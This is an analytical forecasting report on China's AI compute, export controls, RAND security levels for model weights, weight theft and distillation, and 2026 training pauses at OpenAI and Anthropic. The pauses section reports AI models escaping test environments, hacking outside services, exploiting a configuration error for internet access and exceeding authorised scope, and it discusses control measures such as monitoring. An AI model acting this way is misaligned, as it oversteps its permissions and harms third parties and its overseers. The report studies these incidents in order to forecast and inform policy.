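The first two figures follow from CNAS's average and its assumption about the 910D. These are all estimates, not counts of finished chips. The Bloomberg figure covers only Huawei, not rivals such as Cambricon. CNAS warned that output could be much higher if China solved its memory shortage.

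Even the highest estimate of Huawei's output is small next to American output. A Hudson Institute publication cites IFP estimates that American production in 2026 would be equivalent to about 6.9 million Nvidia B300 chips, against 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei. That puts Huawei at about 1% to 2% of the American total. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated that Huawei would make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia that year, and that its share could fall to about 1% by 2028 without foreign memory.

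Huawei's past output is also a poor guide to what Chinese factories can do. According to CNAS, researchers found in late 2024 that Huawei had probably used another company, Sophgo, to obtain nearly three million chips from TSMC in Taiwan for its 910B processors.

### Do controls keep China behind?

Supporters of export controls point to this difference in output. According to CNAS, Chinese AI companies call the chip shortage their main bottleneck. If China gets a fixed number of American chips while American compute triples every year, the American lead grows despite the sales. CNAS still opposed the sales because it thought the chips would help the Chinese military and because each concession makes it easier for chipmakers to ask for the next.

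Critics reply that the controls create a protected market for Huawei. Chinese firms worked harder on their own chips after the first bans in 2022. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* says officials in Washington eventually concluded that selling H200s while withholding newer chips could slow China's push for chip independence. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors.

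The two sides disagree partly about what limits Huawei. If it lacks customers, American chip sales to China would slow its growth, but if it lacks memory and factory capacity, it will sell everything it can make whether or not Nvidia is in the market. The evidence from 2026 favours the view that supply is the limit. CNA reported that by late October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times its price a year earlier. Buyers probably wouldn't pay that much if Huawei had suitable chips to spare.

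Beijing's response also weakens the case for selling chips to China. The Chinese government kept most H200s out while its companies were asking for them, and reportedly wanted those companies to use Chinese chips for inference. It was pursuing independence even when American chips were legally available. Critics of the controls may still be right about the 2030s, because guaranteed customers give Huawei money and a reason to build factories that take years to finish. But for a forecast that ends in 2028, the controls preserve the American lead.

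### How long chips take to affect models

Trump announced the H200 decision in December 2025, and the first reported deliveries came about eight months later. If a company needs two to four months to install the chips and another three to nine to run experiments, train a model and test it, the first models to benefit would appear between January and September 2027, 13 to 21 months after the decision.

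A decision to sell chips affects new models after roughly one to two years. The chips can help a company serve customers before then, because it can run an existing model on them as soon as it has installed them.

Controls on chip-making equipment take longer to affect models, probably three to five years or more. A factory can go on using the machines it already has, and a new factory takes two or three years to build and equip. It then has to raise the share of its chips that work, and developers have to install those chips and train on them. In December 2025, Reuters reported that China had apparently built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. A prototype is still years away from supplying compute.

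Memory controls take effect sooner than equipment controls, because a factory that runs out of high-bandwidth memory cannot finish its processors. Rules on finished chips, rented compute and memory therefore matter most to someone whose median forecast for automated coding is mid-2028. Equipment rules matter more to someone who expects automated coding in the 2030s.

### A worked example

Dean's forecast of 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 implies about 45 million at the end of 2026 and 20 million at the end of 2025. If China had 2 million at the end of 2025, its share was 10%. To keep that share through 2026, China would have to add 2.5 million, and CNAS's estimate of China's domestic chip production is only about a sixth of that.

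The table shows two starting points for the end of 2026. In the low case, China adds 400,000 chips from its own factories and 600,000 through smuggling and other routes, bringing its total to 3 million before any H200s. In the high case, it gets enough from these sources to keep its share of the world total at 10%, or 4.5 million. Each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent and adds to both China's total and the world's.

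| H200s that reach China | Share, low case | Share, high case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| 50,000 | 6.8% | 10.1% |
| 200,000 | 7.1% | 10.4% |
| 600,000 | 7.9% | 11.2% |
| 890,000 (full cap) | 8.5% | 11.7% |

Exports at the full cap would raise China's share by less than two percentage points. The two starting points differ by more than three, so a better count of smuggled and Chinese-made chips would improve the forecast more than a better estimate of the cap. The effect of the exports also shrinks each year unless they continue. By the end of 2027, the same 890,000 chips would be less than 1% of the world total.

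In the low case, exports at the full cap give Chinese developers 30% more compute. This puts them about two and a half months ahead of where they would be without the exports, if their compute and staff otherwise grow at the base-case rates. If their compute only doubles each year, the gain is nearly four months. At the base-case rates, 200,000 chips would put them only about 19 days ahead, and 50,000 about five.

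Losing remote access could cancel out even the full cap. If rented chips supply 24% of Chinese compute, developers who lose all of them fall back about 2.7 months at the base-case rates, or a little over one month if they replace half.

If Nvidia made 890,000 H200s entirely at the expense of American and other customers, those customers would lose about 2% of their compute, which would delay the leading American company in automating coding by about a week. The deliveries so far justify no change to the forecast date.

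### AI 2027's forecasts for China

In August 2026, AI Futures Project still called its 12% figure for China reasonable. Epoch AI's customs-based data, published two months later, support this. They indicate that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in China, including chips China made itself, and 72% in the United States.

Part of the remaining difference depends on what the share includes. Epoch's figure covers chips located in China. If Chinese companies also rent 24% of the compute they use from data centres abroad, their share of the world's compute is about 13%. This is only a rough check, because Epoch's figure and the 24% estimate come from different organisations and cover different periods, but 12% lies between Epoch's figure and 13%.

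The 12% figure may be too high for China's share of compute in 2027. China would have to more than double its compute every year to keep its share, while Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia and Washington is restricting remote access. Large imports from Hong Kong would help for about a year. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia chip that they can buy legally. A reasonable forecast for the end of 2027 would include 12% in its range but have a lower median, perhaps 8% to 10%.

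AI Futures Project was less accurate about how China would organise its research. In its scenario, Beijing brings the leading companies together under DeepCent in mid-2026, gives the group almost half of the country's AI compute and sends most new chips to a single site beside a nuclear power station. In August 2026 the team acknowledged it had seen no such centralised effort. Beijing controls who may import H200s, but it has divided them among competing companies.

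The leading Chinese developer's compute depends more on its share of China's total than on the H200 rule. Dean's forecast implies that the leading American company will have about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. If China has 4.5 million in total, a developer with half of them would have 45% as much compute as the American leader, while one with a tenth would have only 9%. IAPS calculated that 280,000 H200s would put DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, level with xAI's Colossus 2 data centre as of March 2026. The American limit of 75,000 per company is about a quarter of that number, and 10,000 chips are less than 4%.

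Chinese models are closer to American ones than the growth model would predict from compute alone. At the base-case rates, a developer with 9% of the leader's compute would trail by almost two years, but researchers in both countries put the American lead at roughly six months, according to Mint. Followers can use published methods and learn from the leader's released models, and some may steal what they cannot copy openly. The times calculated above for gaining or losing chips are therefore probably too long for Chinese developers while they trail the leader.

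Chinese developers depend more on their own compute if American companies stop publishing methods and releasing their best models, as OpenBrain does in the scenario. In that case, a merger would help the leading Chinese developer more than the chips reportedly stockpiled in Hong Kong would. Raising its share of China's compute from a tenth to half would add 1.8 million H100-equivalents, three times the size of the stockpile.

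## Will model weights be stolen? The security forecast against the record

A Chinese developer with too few chips to train a leading model could still get one by stealing an American company's weights. AI 2027 places such a theft in February 2027. In the growth model, a theft could let the Chinese developer automate coding three to nine months sooner. It would not change when the American company automates coding, unless that company slowed its research to prevent another theft.

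### What each security level should withstand

RAND (2024) set out the five levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* after interviewing about 30 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. For each level, it describes the attack that should be withstood in terms of the attacker's staff, time and budget.

| Level | Attack it should withstand | People | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
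| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by better hackers | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals who take easy opportunities | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state agencies | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million |
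| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists | Several years | $1 billion |

RAND puts a disgruntled researcher in the same class as a criminal gang because defending against either takes similar resources. A developer at SL2 has no reliable protection against its own staff. RAND claims only that a system at SL5, the top of the scale, could "plausibly" stop most top-priority state operations.

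The measures become much more demanding at each level. At SL2, a company keeps its weights on servers and never on laptops. At SL3, it gives fewer people access and makes them work through software that hinders copying. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and SL5 puts stored weights on a network with no outside connection. RAND expects two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

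In 2024 RAND wrote that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Its experts disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) provides a first revision of a standard for SL5 data centres, but companies still have to build those data centres.

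### AI 2027's forecast

Dean turned RAND's descriptions into tests. A developer protects its weights at a given level if it has a 95% chance of stopping that level's class of attacker from stealing them within two months. It protects its secrets at that level if it has the same chance of losing at most one of its ten most important kilobytes of secrets from the past month.

A kilobyte of text is about 150 words, while a thief who wants the weights has to move about two terabytes, or two billion times as much. (Dean puts the ratio at about a million, but his own figures imply two billion.)

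| | American leader, weights | American leader, secrets | Chinese leader, weights | Chinese leader, secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | SL2 | Below SL2 | Little investment | Mostly published |
| 2026 | SL3 | Below SL3 | SL3, after mid-year | SL2 |
| First half of 2027 | SL4, after the theft | Rising | Rising | SL4 by mid-year |
| About the end of 2027 | SL5 | Short of SL5 until 2028 | SL5, a few months earlier | Behind the American leader again |

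Dean expected American companies to improve weight security in 2026 because their models would by then speed up AI research, making a lead over China more valuable. The main technical task was to restrict the fast internet connections out of their data centres. He expected China to reach SL3 once it had merged its leading companies into one project, because it would fear American sabotage.

The forecast for secrets depends largely on how many people know them. Dean estimated that about 1,000 employees of the leading American company had broad access in 2024 and that about 2,000 would have it in 2026. He assumed that 0.5% of them were leaking to China, roughly the share of spies among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project, and that the share would peak at 1%, or about 20 people, in 2026. In the forecast, the company cuts access to 200 people and then to 100 during 2027, and the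 last spy loses access in August.

Dean also polled security professionals at workshops. They largely agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. Most thought that reaching SL5 would require government help and take more than six months.

The 95% standard applies to a single attempt. If a company meets it and faces ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40%. According to RAND, the most capable states can each run more than 100 SL4-class operations a year.

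### What raises the level, and how long it takes

A company can raise its security level with money, specialist staff, restrictions on its researchers and help from the government. The times below for hiring and for restricting access are rough estimates.

| What the company needs | What it provides | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Security software, encryption and outside testers, then special hardware and guarded buildings | Months for the basics, years for buildings and hardware supply chains |
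| Specialist staff | Constant monitoring and experience of state attackers | Three to twelve months, or longer with clearances |
| Tolerance of slower research | Fewer people with access, separated teams, limits on remote work | Weeks |
| Government help | Classified intelligence, vetting and secure sites | One to three years |

Money alone can do little to improve security quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years. A company that spends heavily in 2027 could therefore improve its monitoring that year but still lack an SL5 data centre when it automates coding.

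Restrictions on staff work fastest, but they make research harder. RAND's experts disagreed about whether a company had to cut the number of people with access to its weights to the low tens. Better software can ease this problem for weights by letting most researchers use a model without being able to copy it.

Secrets are harder to separate from daily work. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), identified 44 ways an attacker could obtain them, including a casual conversation or a glance at a screen. Its main remedy is to divide the research into compartments so that few people know all of it. At the fourth level, staff would also face strict travel rules and have to report relationships. At the fifth, nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, although AI researchers often need to combine ideas from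 several areas.

In the base case, a lasting 30% fall in researchers' productivity delays automated coding by about five weeks. That is a small delay for the world as a whole but a serious one for a company whose rival is only a few weeks behind. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security team blamed weak protection partly on an "incentive problem". A company that accepts slower research to protect its weights bears that loss itself, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people.

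Estimates of how fast the government could help differ widely. The think tank IFP proposed a two-to-three-year programme to make SL5 possible. The White House would lead it, with the Defense, Commerce and Energy Departments and the National Security Agency (NSA) taking part, and it would cover hardware, software, people, facilities and security operations. Dean allowed about 12 months to get from SL3 to SL5, but he assumed the government would make it a top priority and AI would by then be superhuman at cybersecurity. If either assumption fails, IFP's estimate is the better guide.

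A company can also fall to a lower security level without changing anything, because the levels depend on what attackers can do. On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though American officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. A company that protects its weights with vulnerable encryption would have to replace that encryption to stay at the same level.

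### How policy changes security

Vetting rules affect how many people a company can safely trust. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include government-standard vetting among the measures for the fourth level, and cleared staff or an equivalent check for the fifth. A private company can check references and watch for unusual behaviour, but it cannot search intelligence files. If the US government opened its clearance system to AI companies, their security would improve only after officials had processed the applications, each of which can take many months. Clearances are also normally limited to American citizens, which would exclude some of the companies' best researchers.

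Cuts to federal cyber agencies have a slower and less direct effect. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies defend their networks, lost about a third of its staff in 2025, according to press reports. Companies can still follow its published guidance, which RAND includes in its measures from SL1 to SL4, but they may find it harder to get warnings and help during an attack. The cuts therefore affect a company's current security level less than they affect how quickly it can reach SL4. The NSA's knowledge of foreign attackers is probably more useful than CISA's help for reaching SL4, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers lack access to classified intelligence of this kind.

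Current laws leave companies much freedom in how they protect model weights. The European Union's AI Act has required "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to explain publicly how they protect unreleased weights. Neither law specifies a RAND security level. A law that required SL4 by a fixed date would change the forecast more, provided companies had enough time to build the facilities.

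Companies have also made voluntary commitments. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers promise to protect their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public promise. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covered attacks by criminals, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not new attacks that a state developed specifically for Anthropic. The company expected to need a higher standard, especially if AI dramatically accelerated research.

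That standard corresponds roughly to SL3. Anthropic rewrote the policy containing it in February 2026, and companies can revise such promises at any time. A commitment is therefore evidence of what a company intends, but a forecaster should change their estimate of the company's security level only when the measures are in place.

### Had the leading companies reached SL3?

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. It cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reads the same report more harshly and describes both companies as below SL3.

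Neither company claimed in its reply that it could withstand an attack by a leading state. Anthropic said that defending against advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment and cooperation with the government, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). OpenAI said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

AI Futures Project had reached a similar judgement in August, when it graded AI 2027's claim that the leading company would be at SL3. It concluded that OpenAI and Anthropic were not at that level because they were not yet secure against their own AI agents. The team was unsure how to fit agents into a scale designed for human attackers, and it acknowledged that the companies might rate better on weight security alone.

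This caveat matters because Dean's forecast was about weights, and the August judgement is good evidence about security in general but weaker evidence about weights. An agent that exceeds its permissions resembles an insider, so a company that cannot contain one probably has weaknesses that a human insider could also exploit. But an agent can misuse a company's network without being able to copy terabytes of weights out of a data centre.

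In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, the SL5 standard's first author, said that weights were still sometimes on researchers' laptops, though she expected companies to confine them increasingly to data centres. A company that still allowed weights on laptops would fall short of RAND's SL2 measures. The talk is undated, so companies may have ended the practice since.

Dean's forecast for American weight security looks about right or slightly early. He expected SL3 during 2026, and the leading companies ended the year near it. His forecast for China is harder to grade. AI Futures Project has seen no sign of the merger that was supposed to bring state-backed security, and leading Chinese developers still have less reason to guard weights they publish.

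### The record of theft

As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Attackers had breached leading AI companies in other ways, including by getting into Microsoft's email systems. Press accounts of the Financial Times report from a year later describe vulnerable companies but no theft.

RAND mentions at least one leading model, and arguably two, that leaked earlier: a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. In both cases, outsiders with permission to use the weights appear to have let them spread. The leaks show that a company can lose a model without a sophisticated attack, but they are little evidence of whether a state could steal one from a guarded data centre.

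The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. National security experts told RAND that the public never hears of the vast majority of top state operations. Suppose a forecaster thought there was a 20% chance that some state had already stolen a leading model, and a one in five chance that the public would have heard about such a theft. Hearing of none should lower the estimate only to about 17%.

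The evidence on stolen secrets is firmer. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing confidential files about the company's AI computing systems for China's benefit, according to the Justice Department. He took the files in 2022 and 2023, well before Dean made his forecast. The case supports Dean's view that one employee can take valuable information out of a company, and it shows that a theft can take years to come to trial.

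A theft specifically in February 2027 is less likely than AI 2027 suggests, because the model worth stealing is behind the scenario's schedule. In August, AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at three-quarters of the scenario's pace. If that continued, a thief who waited for a model like Agent-2 would steal it in about September 2027. Defenders may have used the extra months to improve, but attackers have had the same extra time.

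### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also learn from a model without taking its weights. In distillation, the rival asks the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The copy is usually weaker and still takes chips to train, but the rival avoids some of the work of finding out what good answers look like.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Both companies compete with the developers they accused, and outsiders cannot check most of their evidence. The reported number of exchanges still suggests that copying models through their outputs was already common when weight theft was only a forecast.

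Securing the weights does not stop a rival from training its own model on a model's answers, because a company has to answer customers' questions to earn money. RAND's SL3 measures include a limit on how much a single account can ask, but a rival can get around it by using thousands of accounts. Checking customers' identities and watching for groups of accounts that behave alike would do more.

Distillation also reduces what a rival would gain from stealing weights, because a developer can already stay close behind by copying released models. In August, AI Futures Project cited a lag of about four months on Epoch AI's capability index and suspected that the true gap was wider, which is consistent with the six months Dean assumed. If American companies kept their best models to themselves, rivals could no longer distill those models and would have more reason to steal the weights.

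### How a theft changes a rival's date

In the base case, the leading American company automates coding in 36 months. Suppose a Chinese rival is six months behind and progresses at the same rate, reaching that point in 42 months. In the alternative case, the rival steals the leader's best model after 12 months.

At most, the stolen model lets the rival catch up with the leader and also automate coding in month 36. The rival probably gains less, because the weights do not include the methods for training the next model and it still needs chips to run the stolen one. If only half of the gain lasts, the rival automates coding in month 39.

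The theft is worth more if the rival has been falling behind. If the rival's R&D compute grows 2.5x a year while the leader's grows 3x, the rival would need 49 months to reach the same point without the theft, and the gap between them is already wider by month 12.

| Rival's R&D compute growth | No theft | Theft, half the gain lasts | Theft, all the gain lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 42 months | 39 months | 36 months |
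| 2.5x a year | 49 months | 45 months | 40 months |

Policy changes the chance of each outcome. Suppose there is a 60% chance that China makes a top-priority attempt to steal the model's weights, and that the attempt succeeds 80% of the time against SL3 but 50% of the time against SL4. The chance of theft is then 48% at SL3 and 30% at SL4. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody outside the intelligence agencies has good data on such attempts.

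If cuts to federal help leave the company at SL3 when it would otherwise have reached SL4, the chance of theft rises by 18 percentage points. If a theft would save the rival three months, the rival's average date becomes earlier by 0.18 × 3 months, or about 16 days. If it would save nine months, the average becomes earlier by about seven weeks. A forecaster should report the dates with and without a theft as well as the average, because the rival either has the model or does not.

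*AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". That estimate is too high for China, whose developers are only months behind. It could be right for a country with almost no AI industry, if it had enough chips to use the stolen model.

The same figures show why a company might hesitate to tighten its security. If the measures for SL4 made its researchers 30% less productive, it would certainly lose about five weeks of its lead, while avoiding an average loss of between 16 days and seven weeks. On this calculation, SL4 protects the lead on balance only if a theft would help the rival a great deal. But the stolen model is also dangerous in itself, because a thief can remove its safeguards and pass it to others, and this strengthens the case for SL4.

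### Do foreign staff make theft more likely?

Some people who worry about espionage want AI companies to employ fewer foreigners. A foreign government can threaten an employee's relatives who still live there, appeal to patriotism or arrange for a loyal candidate to apply for a job. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human intelligence (spying through people) as the most serious threat to algorithmic secrets, ahead of hacking.

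But those experts worried about more than foreign spies. They stressed the risk of employees accidentally revealing secrets in conversations or conference talks, which citizens do as well. Bribery also works on people of any nationality.

Dean's estimates allow a rough test. Suppose 2,000 employees have access, half are foreign, and 1% of the 2,000 are leaking. If foreigners are twice as likely to leak as Americans, removing all 1,000 foreigners would still leave about seven people leaking. Even if foreigners are ten times as likely, there is an 84% chance that at least one of the remaining Americans is leaking.

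Limiting access to 100 people, with the same mix of nationalities, lowers that chance to 63%. It would fall to 17% if all 100 were Americans and the tenfold difference were real, so carefully vetting a small group could matter a great deal. There is little public evidence on the actual difference. Excluding foreigners but leaving a thousand people with access would lower the chance much less.

Opponents of such exclusions argue that losing foreign staff would weaken a company's defences. Few security engineers have experience with state attackers, and a company that excludes foreign applicants will take longer to fill its vacancies. Dismissed researchers also take what they know with them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list former employees among the risks that even the least capable attackers can exploit, and a researcher who has to leave the country may get their best remaining offer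 from a rival.

Both arguments have some force, but at different security levels. At SL3, roughly where the leading companies are, the more urgent problems are overly broad access and a shortage of security staff, and excluding foreigners would worsen the shortage. At SL5, a company would restrict its most sensitive work to a small group of cleared people, and most foreign researchers would have to work on something else.

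The $100,000 visa fee had little effect on security. It kept out few new researchers and did not change what existing staff could see, so it is no reason to change the forecast of weight theft.

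## Pauses and limits on the compute used for AI research

A developer can slow its own research by choosing not to train on the chips it has. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this in 2026, after their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast of automated coding excludes self-imposed slowdowns, so a long pause would require a new forecast. The 2026 pauses were too short and too partial to require one, and in the base case they delay an Automated Coder by about a week. AI Futures Project has proposed government rules that would last longer and could delay the stages after automated coding by more than a year.

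### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It resumed each kind of work after securing it. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

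OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The company restarted it on 28 August but still held back some smaller experimental runs, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

A wider pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and running them internally. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. METR and Redwood Research, another safety evaluator, separately reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had patched all the ones that affected its production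 safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic's summer pauses were narrower. After three incidents it disclosed in July, it stopped outside parties' cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). For several weeks it also stopped training unreleased models in higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that most of this training had resumed but some environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring.

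On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay, of at least six weeks, in training the company's next model. Anthropic had moved pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if its safeguards were not good enough by January, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Anthropic had earlier described what appears to be the same delay when it filed to sell shares to the public. In the filing, it said it wanted to protect its weights and intellectual property from theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

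| Company | What it stopped | How the pause ended |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Resumed after two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Resumed on 1 October, after 11 days |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Most resumed by the end of August |
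| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next base model | Due to start in January 2027 at the earliest |

In *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, Mowshowitz stressed that neither company had paused fully over the summer. Each had stopped the work it could not trust but kept preparing new models for release. He thought Anthropic had finished training its early September model some time before releasing it, so the pause gave the company no reason to hold that model back.

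### Why a two-week pause costs less than two weeks

A company that pauses its research still receives new chips, so it loses only the algorithmic progress it would have made during the pause. In the base case, effective compute grows by 1.85 a year on a logarithmic scale, with 1.10 from training compute and 0.75 from algorithms. Algorithms account for 41% of this growth, so stopping all research for two weeks delays a distant milestone by 41% of two weeks, or about six days.

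OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total. If both had stopped all of its research, an Automated Coder would arrive ten days later. But OpenAI said its summer pause "did not halt all research". If half the research continued, the delay is about five days. It may be even shorter, because researchers can still find the ideas they missed once a pause ends.

The same pause causes a longer delay as AI takes over research. If AI assistance has already doubled the pace of progress, algorithms account for 70% of that progress, so stopping all research for 25 days delays the milestone by nearly 18 days. A pause can also delay the milestone by its full length if it interrupts the training run that would have produced the Automated Coder. Anthropic's postponed model could be an example, for people who expect automated coding in 2027. The six-week postponement matters less for a later milestone, because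 by January the company will have about 24% more effective compute for the run than it had in November.

OpenAI said that securing its research had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The delay to automated coding may still be short, because a project can run weeks late without pushing back a milestone two years away by as much. Some of the extra compute use will also continue after the pause. OpenAI now uses other AI systems to monitor its models while they work, and it estimates that this takes about 20% as much compute as the work itself. If half of a company's R&D compute went to work monitored in this way, the monitoring would have the same effect as a 10% rise in the price of compute, which delays automated coding by about four weeks. The new safeguards may therefore delay OpenAI more than the pauses did.

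The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic have a limited effect on when the world reaches a given AI milestone, because the two companies paused different things at different times and neither waited for the other. The pauses justify moving the median forecast by about a week.

### Why a cancelled release need not delay research

According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. About seven weeks later, the company released a successor, which it announced in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

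If a company cancels the release of a model it has already trained, its researchers keep what they learned from the training and can still use the model themselves if they consider it safe enough. The chips that would have served customers also become available for research. OpenAI evidently kept improving its models in the meantime. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and the company's staff had been using the new models before the launch, as Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

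Cancelling a release can still slow research later, because the company earns less and can buy fewer chips. Anthropic warned investors in its filing that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

Limits on internal use affect research sooner than limits on public release. UNN reports that Anthropic postponed the full internal deployment of one of its leading models. Customers wouldn't notice such a delay, but the company's researchers would have a weaker assistant. When a company holds back a model, forecasters should therefore check whether its own staff can use it.

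### Four ways to slow the leading companies

In August 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A week later, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four ways the government could slow American companies on its own. The team had spent less than a week on the proposals and called them tentative.

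Under a full pause, the government would order companies to stop improving their best models, including those they use only internally. It could enforce this by requiring them to use all their compute to serve customers, leaving none for training. Engineers could still make existing models cheaper to run, and companies might generate training data to use after the pause. The AI Futures Project regards a pause as a stopgap until another rule is ready.

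**Minimum shares of compute.** Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving their models. Auditors with wide access to each company would check how it used its chips. A company could try to evade the rule by having a customer generate training data and send it back, so companies would also have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on records of customers' use.

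The publication requirement means regulators don't have to separate safety research from capability research, which would be hard because much research improves both. A company that has to publish what it does with the 25% gains little by using that compute to get ahead, because it would pay for work whose results its competitors could also use. But researchers may avoid testing the company's latest methods for fear of revealing them, which would make the safety work less useful. The team would allow some exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's design, and would start at about 5% rather than 25% while regulators work out the details.

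**Only older models for AI research.** Companies could use a model to conduct or assist AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Customers could have new models before the company's own researchers did. The rule would delay when an AI becomes capable of sabotaging research or passing its own goals on to its successor. Auditors would have to judge which uses of a model count as AI research. The team recommends either this rule or the minimum shares.

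Under a ceiling on assessed risk, the government would set a maximum chance that a company's work leads to a catastrophe, and outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the actual chance. The team's example of a maximum is a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per company per month. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight-hours.

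AI Futures Project considers the risk ceiling the best of the four if assessors can apply it well, because it rewards companies for making their work safer as well as for slowing down. For instance, a company could keep its pace by using a less efficient but safer kind of model. The team also lists serious weaknesses, including that the estimates are subjective, that companies would press assessors to lower them, and that a hostile government could use them to punish a company it disliked. A breach of the ceiling would also be harder to prove than a breach of a compute minimum.

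A monthly ceiling also limits total risk only if the dangerous period is short. In the team's example, three companies work under the rule, and total risk falls from 75% to about 40%. If each company ran a 1% risk every month, the total would reach 40% after about 17 months and keep rising. A longer slowdown would be safer only if assessors lowered the ceiling over time or companies stayed well below it.

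### How long the compute minimums would delay progress

AI Futures Project used the AI Futures Model to estimate the delays that the minimum shares would cause, with the rule starting when a company reaches the Automated Coder milestone. It assumed that published safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute, so companies would in effect have 10% for improving their models. It shows the delays on charts but does not state them in months.

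The base case gives a rough figure for comparison. Suppose a company uses half its compute for R&D, and the rule cuts this to an effective 10%, a fivefold reduction. On the logarithmic scale, the company loses 1.61 in training compute and eventually another 0.80, half as much, in algorithms, for a total of 2.41. At 1.85 a year, it needs about 16 months to make up the loss.

Dean's R&D shares for the leading company, 65% in 2024 and 83% at the end of 2027, imply a larger cut.

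| R&D share before the rule | Effective share after | Size of the cut | Delay in the base case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 5x | 16 months |
| 65% | 10% | 6.5x | 18 months |
| 83% | 10% | 8.3x | 21 months |
| 83% | 5% (safety research adds nothing) | 16.6x | 27 months |

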